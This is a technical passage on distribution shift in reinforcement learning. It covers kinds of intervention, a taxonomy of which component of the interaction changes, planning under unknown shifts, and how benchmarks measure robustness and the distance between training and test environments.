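Shifts belong to a larger class that Richens and Everitt call *local interventions*. A local intervention applies a map $f$ to the value the variable would otherwise have had, without looking at any other variable in the model:

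$$
P(z \mid x; \sigma) = \sum_{z':\, f(z') = z} P(z' \mid x).
$$

The sum runs over all the old values that $f$ maps to $z$. If $f$ is a constant function, the result is a hard intervention. If $f(z) = z + k$, it is a shift, and for a true-or-false variable, $f$ can swap the two values. Hiding an input from the policy also belongs to this class. Richens and Everitt use the class because it makes sense whatever the causal structure is. A general soft intervention may not make sense, since making $Y$ depend on $X$ would create a loop if $Y$ already causes $X$. Their theorems concern agents that must adapt to interventions in this class.

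A local intervention on an observed signal is attractive to testers because they can implement it with a few lines of code between the environment and the policy. The code alters the reading before passing it on, without changing the simulator. (If the signal also affected other parts of the environment, the alteration would have to reach them too.) Caron and colleagues' reversal can be implemented this way as long as the sensor noise is symmetric around 0, because $-(X + \varepsilon_Z)$ then has the same distribution as $-X + \varepsilon_Z$.

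A test described only as "rescaling the signal" could mean multiplying the reading or changing the coefficient on $X$ in the function that produces it. Doubling the reading gives $2X + 2\varepsilon_Z$, which also doubles the noise. The miscalibrated display in the block-pushing example followed $2X + \varepsilon_Z$, which measures $X$ more precisely than the original signal, so no edit to the original reading can produce it. The weakened signal $0.8X + \varepsilon_Z$ can be produced by multiplying the reading by 0.8 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.06.

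### What the policy receives

Suppose $X$ is 0.5. The table gives the average reading after each change and the typical error of an observer who uses the new equation to estimate $X$ from the reading.

| Signal | Equation for $Z$ | Average reading at $X = 0.5$ | Error in recovering $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $X + \varepsilon_Z$ | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Fixed at 0 | $0$ | 0 | cannot be recovered |
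| Shifted by 0.8 | $X + 0.8 + \varepsilon_Z$ | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Weakened | $0.8X + \varepsilon_Z$ | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Extra noise | $X + \varepsilon_Z + \text{noise}$ | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Reversed | $-X + \varepsilon_Z$ | −0.5 | 0.10 |

The fixed signal carries no information about $X$. The reversed signal carries as much as it did in training, but a policy that still responds to it in the same way will act as if $X$ had the opposite sign. The weakened signal is still informative and has the correct sign, but it is a little too small.

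The amount of information left in a signal is therefore a poor predictor of how much return a policy will lose after a change. The policy with $b = 0.6$ keeps nearly all of its return when the signal is stuck at 0 and carries no information, but loses nearly all of it when the signal is reversed, even though the reversed signal is still fully informative.

### Conflicting names

Tian and Pearl, in *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2001), wanted to infer causes from the effects of sudden events such as epidemics and labor disputes. They define a *mechanism change* as a change to the parameters of one variable's conditional distribution that leaves its set of direct causes the same. Fixing the variable at one value is a special case. In 2004, Korb and colleagues distinguished *independent* interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, from *dependent* ones, which don't. Eberhardt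 and Scheines call these *structural* and *parametric* interventions, and the usual names today are hard and soft.

These pairs of names mostly correspond, but researchers disagree about whether the classes overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a soft intervention as replacing a variable's function with any other function. A constant is a function, so every hard intervention is also a soft one under this definition. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) defines a soft intervention as one after which the original causes still influence the variable, and states that neither class is more general than the other. A claim that a policy is robust to all soft interventions therefore covers a jammed signal only under the first definition.

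Definitions also disagree about interventions that replace a variable's value with random noise. Suppose a sensor comes loose from the block and reports only its own noise, $Z_t \leftarrow \varepsilon_{Z,t}$. Ghassami and colleagues call this a hard intervention because $X$ no longer influences $Z_t$. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) reserves "hard" for setting a variable to a constant and calls an intervention soft if the new function keeps at least one of its old inputs. The noise is one of those inputs, so this intervention is soft by Beretta's definition.

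"Structural" and "parametric" are the most likely of these terms to mislead. In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) call a change parametric if it alters only the numbers in a variable's conditional distribution, and structural if it alters which variables are direct causes. They count fixing a variable at a value as parametric, but it is structural by Eberhardt and Scheines' definition because it cuts the variable off from its causes.

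"Mechanism change" is also used more broadly. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) applies it to any change in a variable's distribution given its direct causes. Dai, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *When Selection Meets Intervention*, use it for the effect of any intervention. In the narrower sense used here, a mechanism change leaves the variable dependent on its causes. Anything that removes this dependence is a hard intervention, whether the new value is constant or random. This distinction follows Ghassami and colleagues and keeps the two kinds of test separate enough to compare.

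The boundary is still somewhat artificial. Eberhardt and Scheines describe their two classes as opposite ends of a continuum. For example, the signal $kX + \varepsilon_Z$ depends less on $X$ as $k$ falls from 1 towards 0. Setting $k = 0.01$ is formally a mechanism change and setting $k = 0$ is a hard intervention, but the policy with $b = 0.4$ earns 19.72 in both cases.

### The choice of variables

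So far $k$ has been a fixed number inside the equation for $Z$. It could just as well be a variable:

$$
\begin{aligned}
K &\leftarrow 1 \\
Z_t &\leftarrow K X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The reversal is now $do(K = -1)$, a hard intervention on $K$ that leaves the equation for $Z$ unchanged. Only the list of variables has changed, not the environment, so the policy with $b = 0.4$ still earns 19.36.

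The same step works for any mechanism change. Eberhardt and Scheines represent an intervention as an extra variable, a switch with an arrow to the variable it alters. The old mechanism applies when the switch is off, and the new one applies when it is on. Once the switch is included among the variables, every altered environment is the result of setting a switch. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that soft interventions on single variables behave exactly like hard interventions on a new set of variables whose values are the possible mechanisms.

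They also give an example that needs no switch. Suppose a variable is a whole number, and an intervention fixes one of its digits. The number still depends on its causes through the other digits, so this is a mechanism change for the number. If each digit is a separate variable, the same intervention is a hard intervention on one digit. A display with a stuck digit would be a physical version.

The distinction is more than a matter of wording, because once the list of variables is settled, an experiment can test whether moving $X$ changes the distribution of $Z$. It does after the reversal and doesn't after the signal sticks, whether or not $K$ is on the list. The list does affect which variable the tester counts as the target. Two laboratories could run the same reversal and correctly report it differently, one as a hard intervention on the sensor's gain and the other as a mechanism change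 in its reading. A comparison of the two kinds of shift has to use one list throughout, or the result could depend on the labels.

Some lists also don't make clear what the tester did. Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. "Disabling the signal" probably fails this requirement. A disabled sensor might output 0, its maximum or its last reading, and in the linear task a signal stuck at 0.8 does far more damage than one stuck at 0. A variable that only records whether the signal is working would hide this difference.

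### Mass and friction in a simulator

Physical parameters are the most common case where both descriptions apply. Ignoring friction, a simulator might update a block's speed $u$ by

$$
u_{t+1} \leftarrow u_t + \frac{F_t}{m}\,\Delta t,
$$

where $F_t$ is the force on the block, $m$ its mass and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step. Changing the mass from 0.04 to 0.08 is a hard intervention on $m$. If the list contains only the state and the action, the same edit is a mechanism change, because the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ now gives half the change in speed for the same force. The next state still depends on the current state and the action, but by a different rule. Richens and Everitt count changes to a transition function among the shifts that an intervention can produce.

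The second description is closer to the policy's situation when it can't observe the mass, as in the *CausalWorld* pushing task. A change in $m$ then reaches the policy only through observations of a block that responds less to each push.

The mass $m$ usually has no causes inside the simulator, which samples a value at the start of an episode. A hard intervention then has no dependence to remove, so hard and soft interventions are equivalent for $m$ itself. Drawing the mass from a new range only replaces $P(m)$ with $P'(m)$. Friction, however, can depend on other variables. If a simulator calculates friction from how wet the floor is, setting the friction directly removes the effect of the water, whereas wetting the floor keeps that effect and changes the friction through it.

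### How long a change lasts

A 200-step episode has 200 signals, $Z_0$ to $Z_{199}$, each with its own equation. "Fixing the signal" normally means a hard intervention on all of them, but a tester could also fix the signal for a single step. Fixing it at 0.8 for one step lowers the return of the policy with $b = 0.4$ by about 0.01. Fixing it for ten steps lowers the return by about 0.25, and fixing it for the whole episode lowers it by 5.70.

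Duration matters even more for a reversal when $b = 0.6$, because the errors compound. The typical distance of $X$ from 0 is 0.12 in training, 0.18 after one reversed step, and about 0.5 after five. After ten, it would exceed 1 without the limits. A test with brief reversals could easily miss the failure.

When a variable carries over from step to step, how long an intervention lasts can change the nature of the task. Setting the block's position once moves the block somewhere else, and the policy can then push it back. Setting the position at every step holds the block in place, so no action can move it.

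A tester who adds random noise to the signal also has to decide whether to draw a new value at each step or draw one at the start and keep it for the whole episode. In the linear task, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the policy with $b = 0.4$ has an average return of 19.48 either way. But keeping one value for the whole episode makes some episodes harder than others. The expected return is 19.77 when the value is 0 and 18.62 when it is 0.6.

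### A procedure for describing a change

Because the names are so unreliable, a test report should describe the change itself. Four steps are enough:

1. **Fix the list of variables.** Decide whether parameters such as a sensor's gain or a block's mass are on the list, and use the same list for every test in the comparison.
2. **Write the altered equation before and after the change.** Include the noise, since $2X + \varepsilon_Z$ and $2X + 2\varepsilon_Z$ are different tests.
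3. **State which dependencies survive.** For each direct cause in the old equation, say whether moving it would still affect the variable, and name any new causes.
4. **State how many time steps the change lasts.** Give the first and last step, and say whether any random value is drawn once or at every step.

A gauge that freezes shows why the third step is worth writing out. Suppose the signal sticks at its last reading, $Z_{50}$, for ten steps. With $X$, $Z$, $A$ and $R$ at each step as the variables, the equations are

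$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow X_t + \varepsilon_{Z,t} \\
\text{after:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow Z_{50} \qquad \text{for } t = 51, \ldots, 60.
\end{aligned}
$$

By Richens and Everitt's definition, this is a soft intervention with a new direct cause, because the signal depends on $X_{50}$ through the old reading. It looks like a hard intervention because the signal no longer depends on the current $X_t$. Readers can tell what happened from the equations and dates, but not from the terms "hard" and "soft" alone.

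## Which component changes, and whether the best behaviour changes with it

A policy can lose return after a shift because it relied on something it should have ignored, or because the change made its old behaviour wrong. Writing out the altered equation makes the test reproducible but doesn't show which of these happened. Wibowo and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. For interpreting a score, it matters more whether the policy that was best in training is still best after the change. Neither the part that changed nor the type of change, hard intervention or mechanism change, is enough to determine this.

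### Five components

For one step of interaction, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$, Wibowo and colleagues write the joint distribution as

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

A separate function generates each factor. The table gives an example of a change to each for the block-pushing robot.

| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
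|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | The block starts at the other end of the floor |
| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | Someone knocks the camera, so the same scene gives a different image |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers and sometimes picks another action |
| Transition | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | The block is heavier and moves less for the same push |
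| Reward | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | The scoring rule starts to deduct points for energy use |

The state is a separate factor only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the previous transition. If the robot spends more time far from the goal because the block is heavier, only the transition has shifted, and the new mix of states is a consequence. The third component covers how a device runs the policy. It excludes training updates to the policy's parameters, so learning doesn't count as a shift.

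Some changes are harder to assign to a component. Wibowo and colleagues count an object's color as part of the initial state, because the simulator sets it at reset, but a light that moves during the episode as part of the transition. Random noise added to an action also belongs to the transition, since $a$ is the action the policy chose. In the linear task, the state is $X$ and the observation is the pair $(X, Z)$, so fixing the signal and reversing it are both observation shifts. If $Z$ were a physical lamp that the tester listed as part of the state, the same changes would be transition shifts.

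Shifts in two components can also hide each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. After a shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The first image shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, so comparing only the first images would show no difference. Once the agent moves, the image moves the wrong way, which can reveal the change.

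### Changes that alter the best policy

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) call a change behavioral if it would require an expert policy to act differently. For a robot told to put a carrot on a plate, a new table color is a purely visual change. A higher table is both visual and behavioral, because the robot can see the difference and has to reach differently. A change in the carrot's mass or friction can be behavioral without being visible.

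Knowing the component isn't enough to tell whether a change is behavioral. Three transition shifts in the linear task illustrate this, starting from the policy that is best in training, $A_t = -X_t$, which earns 19.80:

- If the random disturbance to $X$ doubles, the same policy is still the best one, but its return falls to 19.20 because the task is harder.
- If each action has only half its former effect, the best policy becomes $A_t = -2X_t$. The old policy leaves half the error behind at each step and earns 19.73, so its regret is only 0.07.
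- If someone wires the actuator backwards, the best policy becomes $A_t = X_t$. The old policy doubles the error at every step until $X$ reaches a limit, where the reward is 0.

The second case is a useful warning that a new best policy doesn't always mean a large loss for the old one.

When the best policy stays the same after the shift, regret points to a fault in what the learned policy picked up in training, such as reliance on a shortcut variable. When the best policy changes, even a policy that learned the training task perfectly can fail, so failure is not good evidence of a shortcut. In that case, the test measures whether the policy can adapt, or whether its training happened to cover the new situation.

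When only the reward changes, a fixed policy that doesn't receive the reward as an input acts as it did before, so a zero-shot test only rescores the old behavior under the new reward.

### Two buttons and a hidden swap

A robot faces two buttons and presses one at each of 200 steps. In training, the right button always dispenses a token worth 1 and the left button does nothing. In the altered environment, someone has swapped the wires behind the panel, but the panel looks the same.

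A policy without memory that presses the right button with probability $p$ averages $200p$ tokens with the original wiring and $200(1-p)$ after the swap. The best policy for either wiring earns 200, so the regrets are $200(1-p)$ and $200p$, which always add up to 200. Pressing only the right button gives a regret of 0 with the original wiring and 200 after the swap, while pressing each button with equal probability gives an average regret of 100 in both environments.

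Memory removes nearly all of this loss. A policy that presses the right button first, and switches to the left if no token comes out, earns 200 with the original wiring and 199 after the swap. If a red lamp lights up whenever the wires are swapped, even a policy without memory can earn 200 in both environments by pressing left when the lamp is on. The conflict exists only when the same information calls for different actions in the two environments.

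Training still has to reward the policy for using its memory or the lamp. With the original wiring, the right button never fails, so nothing in training rewards switching after a failure. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) found this problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. In their task, an agent guesses the label of a clothing image, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it guesses correctly. They trained an agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. On new images, when the agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. A variant that tried the labels in order of confidence did equally well in training and better on new images. Ghosh and colleagues argue that unfamiliar test conditions act like a hidden part of the state, even if the agent can observe everything, because limited training leaves it uncertain what its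 observations imply.

A common remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains one policy across many versions of a simulator, for instance with different amounts of friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares an ideally trained policy of this kind with the best policy for the true environment. If the policy has memory and the simulator has a finite set of versions that includes the true one, its total loss over $H$ steps grows roughly like $\sqrt{H}$ at worst. If, in addition, every two versions differ clearly somewhere, the loss grows only like a power of $\log H$. Without memory, the worst-case loss is proportional to $H$, as it is with the buttons.

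Their result also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time. If pressing the wrong button locked the panel, a single experiment could ruin the whole episode, and remembering the result would not help the agent recover.

Memory can help even when the policy never identifies its environment. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers the system $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the action and the hidden coefficient $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. A memoryless linear rule $u_t = kx_t$ keeps $x$ from growing only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1, so $k$ must be negative when $a$ is 1.1 and positive when $a$ is −1.1. But the rule $u_t = -0.21x_{t-1}$ works for both, shrinking $x$ by about 15 percent per step in the long run. Without any action, the system multiplies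 $x$ by $a^2 = 1.21$ over two steps for either value of $a$, so an action with the opposite sign to $x_{t-1}$ counters the growth in both cases.

This rule is safe but far from optimal. With random disturbances of variance 1, the average of $x^2$ settles at about 6, while a controller given the value of $a$ could keep it at 1. To get closer to 1, the agent has to identify the environment.

### Planning with beliefs about the shift

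A planner can explicitly infer which component has changed. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent can't see the full state, so it keeps a belief that assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the POMDP a causal model with one mechanism per state variable, and represent each possible shift as an intervention $\sigma$ on those mechanisms. The planner keeps a joint belief $b(s, \sigma)$ about the state and the shift.

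After action $a$ and observation $o'$, the new belief $b'$ satisfies

$$b'(s', \sigma) \;\propto\; O(s', o') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a; \sigma)\, b(s, \sigma).$$

$P(s' \mid s, a; \sigma)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ if shift $\sigma$ has occurred. It is a product with one factor for each state variable. The term $O(s', o')$ is 1 if the observation is compatible with $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The sign $\propto$ means that the planner then rescales the results to add up to 1. The planner needs a joint belief over state and shift because the same observation can be evidence about both. For example, a delivery rover that moves more slowly than expected might be on a slope, or in a city where all the roads are icy.

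Making the buttons unreliable shows how the update works. Suppose the correct button dispenses a token 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent, and let $q$ be the planner's probability that someone has swapped the wires. Starting at $q = 0.05$, one failure of the right button raises $q$ to 0.17, a second to 0.46 and a third to 0.77. The expected number of tokens from the next press is $0.8 - 0.6q$ for the right button and $0.2 + 0.6q$ for the left. These are equal at $q = 0.5$, so the planner switches after the third failure. In this example both buttons are equally informative, so the planner never has to choose the button with fewer expected tokens to learn more.

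The best expected reward for one press is the higher of two straight lines in $q$. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a plan of any finite length is likewise the maximum of a set of linear functions of the joint belief. Standard exact methods for POMDPs store and compare such functions, so they still apply when the shift is unknown. They can still be very slow, since the number of functions may grow quickly with the length of the plan.

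Sometimes more than one shift fits the data. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that someone alters so that it lands heads three quarters of the time. The alteration could leave heads unchanged and turn half of all tails into heads, or it could turn every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. Both give the same frequencies for this coin, but a coin that originally always landed heads would still do so under the first alteration and would land heads only half the time under the second. A planner with a belief over shifts can allow for both alterations until it meets a situation where their effects differ.

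Ceriscioli and Mohan's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The true shift must be among those the planner considers, and the reward function stays the same. Their framework treats sensor readings as state variables, so it can represent a broken sensor.

### Zero-shot losses on two benchmarks

Wibowo and colleagues use results from two existing collections of tests to argue that robustness depends on which component changes. The first is *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), which adds disturbances to standard simulated control tasks. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Researchers trained it without noise, then added random noise during testing. They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

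| Standard deviation of the noise | Return, noise on observations | Return, noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5751 | 5751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3072 |

With noise of 0.10, the loss is 84 percent for observations and 34 percent for actions. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations don't make equally strong changes, so these losses don't establish that PPO is more sensitive to its sensors than to its motors. An error of 0.1 in a measured joint angle and an error of 0.1 in a motor command are different physical quantities, and "Constructing near and far test environments" covers how to put them on a scale. Noisy observations also change the best policy, which would now average over several readings, so some of the 84 percent may be unavoidable. Training a reference policy with the noise would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

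For reward noise, the researchers compared three differently trained policies in one environment, so the results don't show how a finished policy responds to a shift. Policies trained with reward noise of 0.10 and 0.15 returned 6812 and 6351 in tests without noise, both better than the original policy's 5751.

The second collection is *RL-ViGen* (2023), which tests policies that learn from images. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three methods on tasks with a simulated robotic hand, such as opening a door and using a hammer. PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on photographs, and SGQN learns to identify the pixels that matter for its decisions. VRL3 has no special method for handling visual changes.

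| Method | End of training | Color, easy | Color, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G is clearly better than SGQN under the hard color change but clearly worse under the hard camera change. They are almost level in the easy versions. VRL3 has the highest training score and handles a small camera movement reasonably well, but it fails completely as soon as the colors change. None of these changes alters what the hand should do, so the losses reflect how the methods process images. A tester who tried only the color change or only the camera change would have picked the wrong method for the other.

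The driving results better illustrate why knowing which component changes isn't enough. Wibowo and colleagues assign both weather and road layout to the initial state. A method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 in the easy weather test and 3.3 on new layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. A change of light mostly doesn't change the right steering, but a roundabout requires maneuvers that the highway training never did. However, *RL-ViGen* ran the layout tests in heavy rain at sunset, and SVEA's return in the hard weather test was 22, so bad weather probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

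Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training scores for *RL-ViGen* by reading them off published learning curves and averaging the last 10 percent of training. Their percentage losses are therefore approximate, and they don't claim statistical significance for the differences. "Easy" and "hard" mean different things in different environments. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN doesn't depend on the estimates, because it appears in the test scores.

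### Immediate loss, recovery and the shift adaptation score

These benchmark tests measure the loss with the policy's parameters fixed. An agent that keeps training after the change might lose a lot at first but recover quickly, or lose little but never recover. Wibowo and colleagues propose separate measures for the initial loss and the recovery.

They first rescale performance to a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. The *immediate shift impact* is $Z$ at the first measurement after the shift minus $Z$ at the last one before it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. The *shift adaptation score*, or SAS, summarizes what happens over a window of length $H_{\text{post}}$ after the shift:

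$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the performance at the end of the window, and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is how far it has risen from its lowest point. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time until performance reaches a chosen target after that lowest point. It equals the length of the window if performance never reaches the target, and 0 if performance never drops below its earlier average or never drops below the target. Slow recovery lowers the score, but less so for an agent that rebounds strongly or finishes high.

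$Z_{\text{final}}$ starts from the average performance in the window, $Z_{\text{post}}$, and moves it towards the average before the shift, $Z_{\text{pre}}$:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}).$$

A questionable side effect is that $Z_{\text{final}}$ gives some credit for skill before the shift. An agent whose average drops from 0.9 to 0.5 scores 0.63, while one that stays at 0.5 throughout scores 0.5, even though only the first lost performance. The separate parts of the score are better for judging adaptation alone.

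### One change at a time in a gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues built a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a target so they could compare all five components in one environment. The agent sees a square of cells around itself and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, which, like PPO, learns from recent experience. After episode 250 of 400, they changed one component and let training continue. The table gives the average SAS over five runs, with a recovery target of 0.90.

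| Component | Before → after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Start on the bottom side → on the right side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | Normal view → view displaced by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Exact action scores → rounded scores | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition | Obstacles stand still → move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
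| Reward | Step −0.0001, obstacle −10, target +10 → step −0.1, obstacle −1, target +1 | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Moving obstacles were the easiest change for DQN and the hardest for the other two algorithms. DQN's success rate averaged 0.958 over the 50 episodes before the shift. With moving obstacles, it fell to 0.660 at its lowest and ended at 0.912. With the displaced view, it fell to 0.168 and recovered to 0.612. PPO's success rate ended at 0.900 with the displaced view and 0.404 with moving obstacles.

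Rounding the action scores leaves the best policy unchanged, and all three methods handled it fairly well. Displacing the view changes which action is best for a given view. Changing the starting side may do so too, although it looks harmless. If the visible square is small, the middle of the grid looks the same whether the agent comes from the bottom or the right, but the target may lie in a different direction. That might be why DQN scored lowest on this change.

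The reward change reduces the penalty for hitting an obstacle from that of 100,000 steps to that of 10. The success rate measures only whether the agent reaches the target, so the new penalty can affect the success rate only through what the agent learns after the change.

The experiment gives little information about immediate loss, because each reported success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes and a single new episode can change it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate impact after the change of starting side was −0.020, the largest possible drop, so the first new episode failed in all five runs. That result doesn't show how often the unadapted policy would have failed over many episodes.

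Recovery is also hard to compare across methods. Before the shift, A2C averaged 0.813 and PPO about 0.73, so both had to exceed their earlier averages to reach the target of 0.90. PPO was still improving, and its average with the displaced view rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.756. PPO did better still in the runs without a shift, so the shift did harm its performance.

Wibowo and colleagues report wide variation between runs, and several differences between methods are small relative to that variation. They tried only one change per component, so a larger displacement of the view or coarser rounding could produce a different ranking. They conclude that researchers who claim robustness should name the components and changes they tested. Researchers should also state whether the best policy changed, since a low DQN score after the rounding would need a different explanation from a low score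 after the displaced view.

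## Constructing near and far test environments

After choosing an equation to alter, a tester has to decide how far to move it from its training form. The labels "near" and "far" are useful only if they refer to a stated scale, and reasonable scales can rank two environments differently by their distance from training. On one such scale, the "near" test in the linear version of Caron and colleagues' task is slightly further from training than the "far" test.

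### Near and far in image benchmarks

The terms "near" and "far" are common in research on *out-of-distribution detection*, where a program has to flag images that belong to none of the classes it learned. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of such tests, defines near datasets as ones that differ from the training images only in what they show, and far datasets as ones that also differ obviously in style. For a classifier of handwritten digits, letters and clothing on a similar plain background are near, while textures and photographs are far. So the terms describe a kind of shift as well as a distance, much as they did in Caron and colleagues' experiment.

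*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats near images as hard to detect and far images as easy. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, a photograph of a bottle is near and a handwritten digit is far. The bottle looks more like the training images, so it should be harder to flag as unfamiliar. The paper scores a detector by the probability that it ranks an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. A detector that relies on the classifier's highest class probability scores 88.0 percent on the near images and 90.7 percent on the far ones. With CIFAR-100 and its hundred classes, the same detector scores 80.3 percent on the near images and 77.8 percent on the far ones, so near images aren't always harder.

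Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other images resemble ImageNet's thousand classes, so they grouped the test datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The simple detector scores 76.0 percent on the near group and 85.2 percent on the far group. Grouping datasets by detector performance should produce such gaps, though Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty.

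A control policy may show the opposite order, because it has to act in the new situation rather than detect it. A 5 percent increase in a block's weight is hard to detect, but the robot can still push the block easily. A tenfold increase is easy to detect but may leave the robot unable to move the block.

Researchers can measure how far test data are from training data instead of judging by eye. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a common space. They compute four distances between training and test datasets in that space, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the test datasets into near, mid and far. Photographs of house numbers are mid for classifiers trained on the CIFAR datasets but far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.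 The distance therefore depends on both datasets. Similarly, a control environment is near or far only relative to what a particular agent trained on.

### Distance between parameters

The simplest way to measure how far a control task's test environment is from training is the difference between their parameter values. *CARL* (2021) varies gravity in a task where an agent lands a spacecraft. The agent trained on 100 gravities drawn from a distribution centered on Mars's gravity, and a planet counts as in distribution if its gravity lies within the central 95 percent of that distribution. Landing scores on Mars and the Moon were the closest to those in training. The agent sometimes landed on Earth and Neptune too, but it crashed more often where gravity was high.

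The result depends on direction as well as distance, and the distance depends heavily on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The Moon's gravity is about 2.1 m/s² below that of Mars, and Earth's is about 6.1 m/s² above it, so Earth's gravity is nearly three times as far from the Martian value when measured as a difference. Measured as a ratio, the two are almost equally far, since Martian gravity is 2.3 times the Moon's and Earth's is 2.6 times that of Mars.

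Different parameters have different units, so changes to them can't be compared directly. Dividing each change by the parameter's standard deviation in training gives a common scale, provided that the parameter varied in training. If it was constant, its standard deviation is zero, and any change, however small, counts as infinitely far.

Small parameter changes can also have large effects because errors build up in a closed loop. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives an upper limit on the difference in return between a training and a test environment. The part of the limit that comes from altered dynamics is

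$$\lambda\,\zeta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \frac{\nu^t - 1}{\nu - 1}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the most that the alteration can change the next state, and $\nu$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing difference between two states. The constant $\lambda$ converts differences in state into differences in reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The fraction is the accumulated effect after $t$ steps. After ten steps it is about 4.5 if $\nu = 0.8$ and about 26 if $\nu = 1.2$. An alteration that is harmless in a task that corrects errors can therefore cause a large loss in one that amplifies them. The formula gives only an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

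### Inside or outside the training range

Another common practice is to check only whether a test value falls inside the training range. This avoids the problem of units but treats a value just outside the range like one far beyond it. It can also be misleading inside the range. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers often test navigation agents on goals left out of training, but an agent may reach such a goal by interpolating between goals it was trained on.

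To make the test harder, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* places goals and obstacles towards the center of the area in training and towards the edge in testing. A single parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the training and test distributions are separated. The paper measures this separation by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all positions. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows and their overlap vanishes.

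Total variation distance works well for partly overlapping ranges, but it reaches its maximum of 1 once they no longer overlap. A test range that begins where the training range ends therefore gets the same distance as one much further out. The *Wasserstein distance* keeps growing as the ranges move apart, because it is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, however, it depends on the variable's units.

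### Distance between visited states

A tester can also compare the situations an agent meets in training and in the test. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) does this with the Wasserstein distance for continuous states and actions, and with the Jensen-Shannon distance for discrete actions. The Jensen-Shannon distance reflects how easily someone could tell which of two distributions a sample came from. The paper also compared 100,000 starting states in each of several common control tasks. The starting states varied extremely little in tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, so new episodes of these tasks are hardly a shift.

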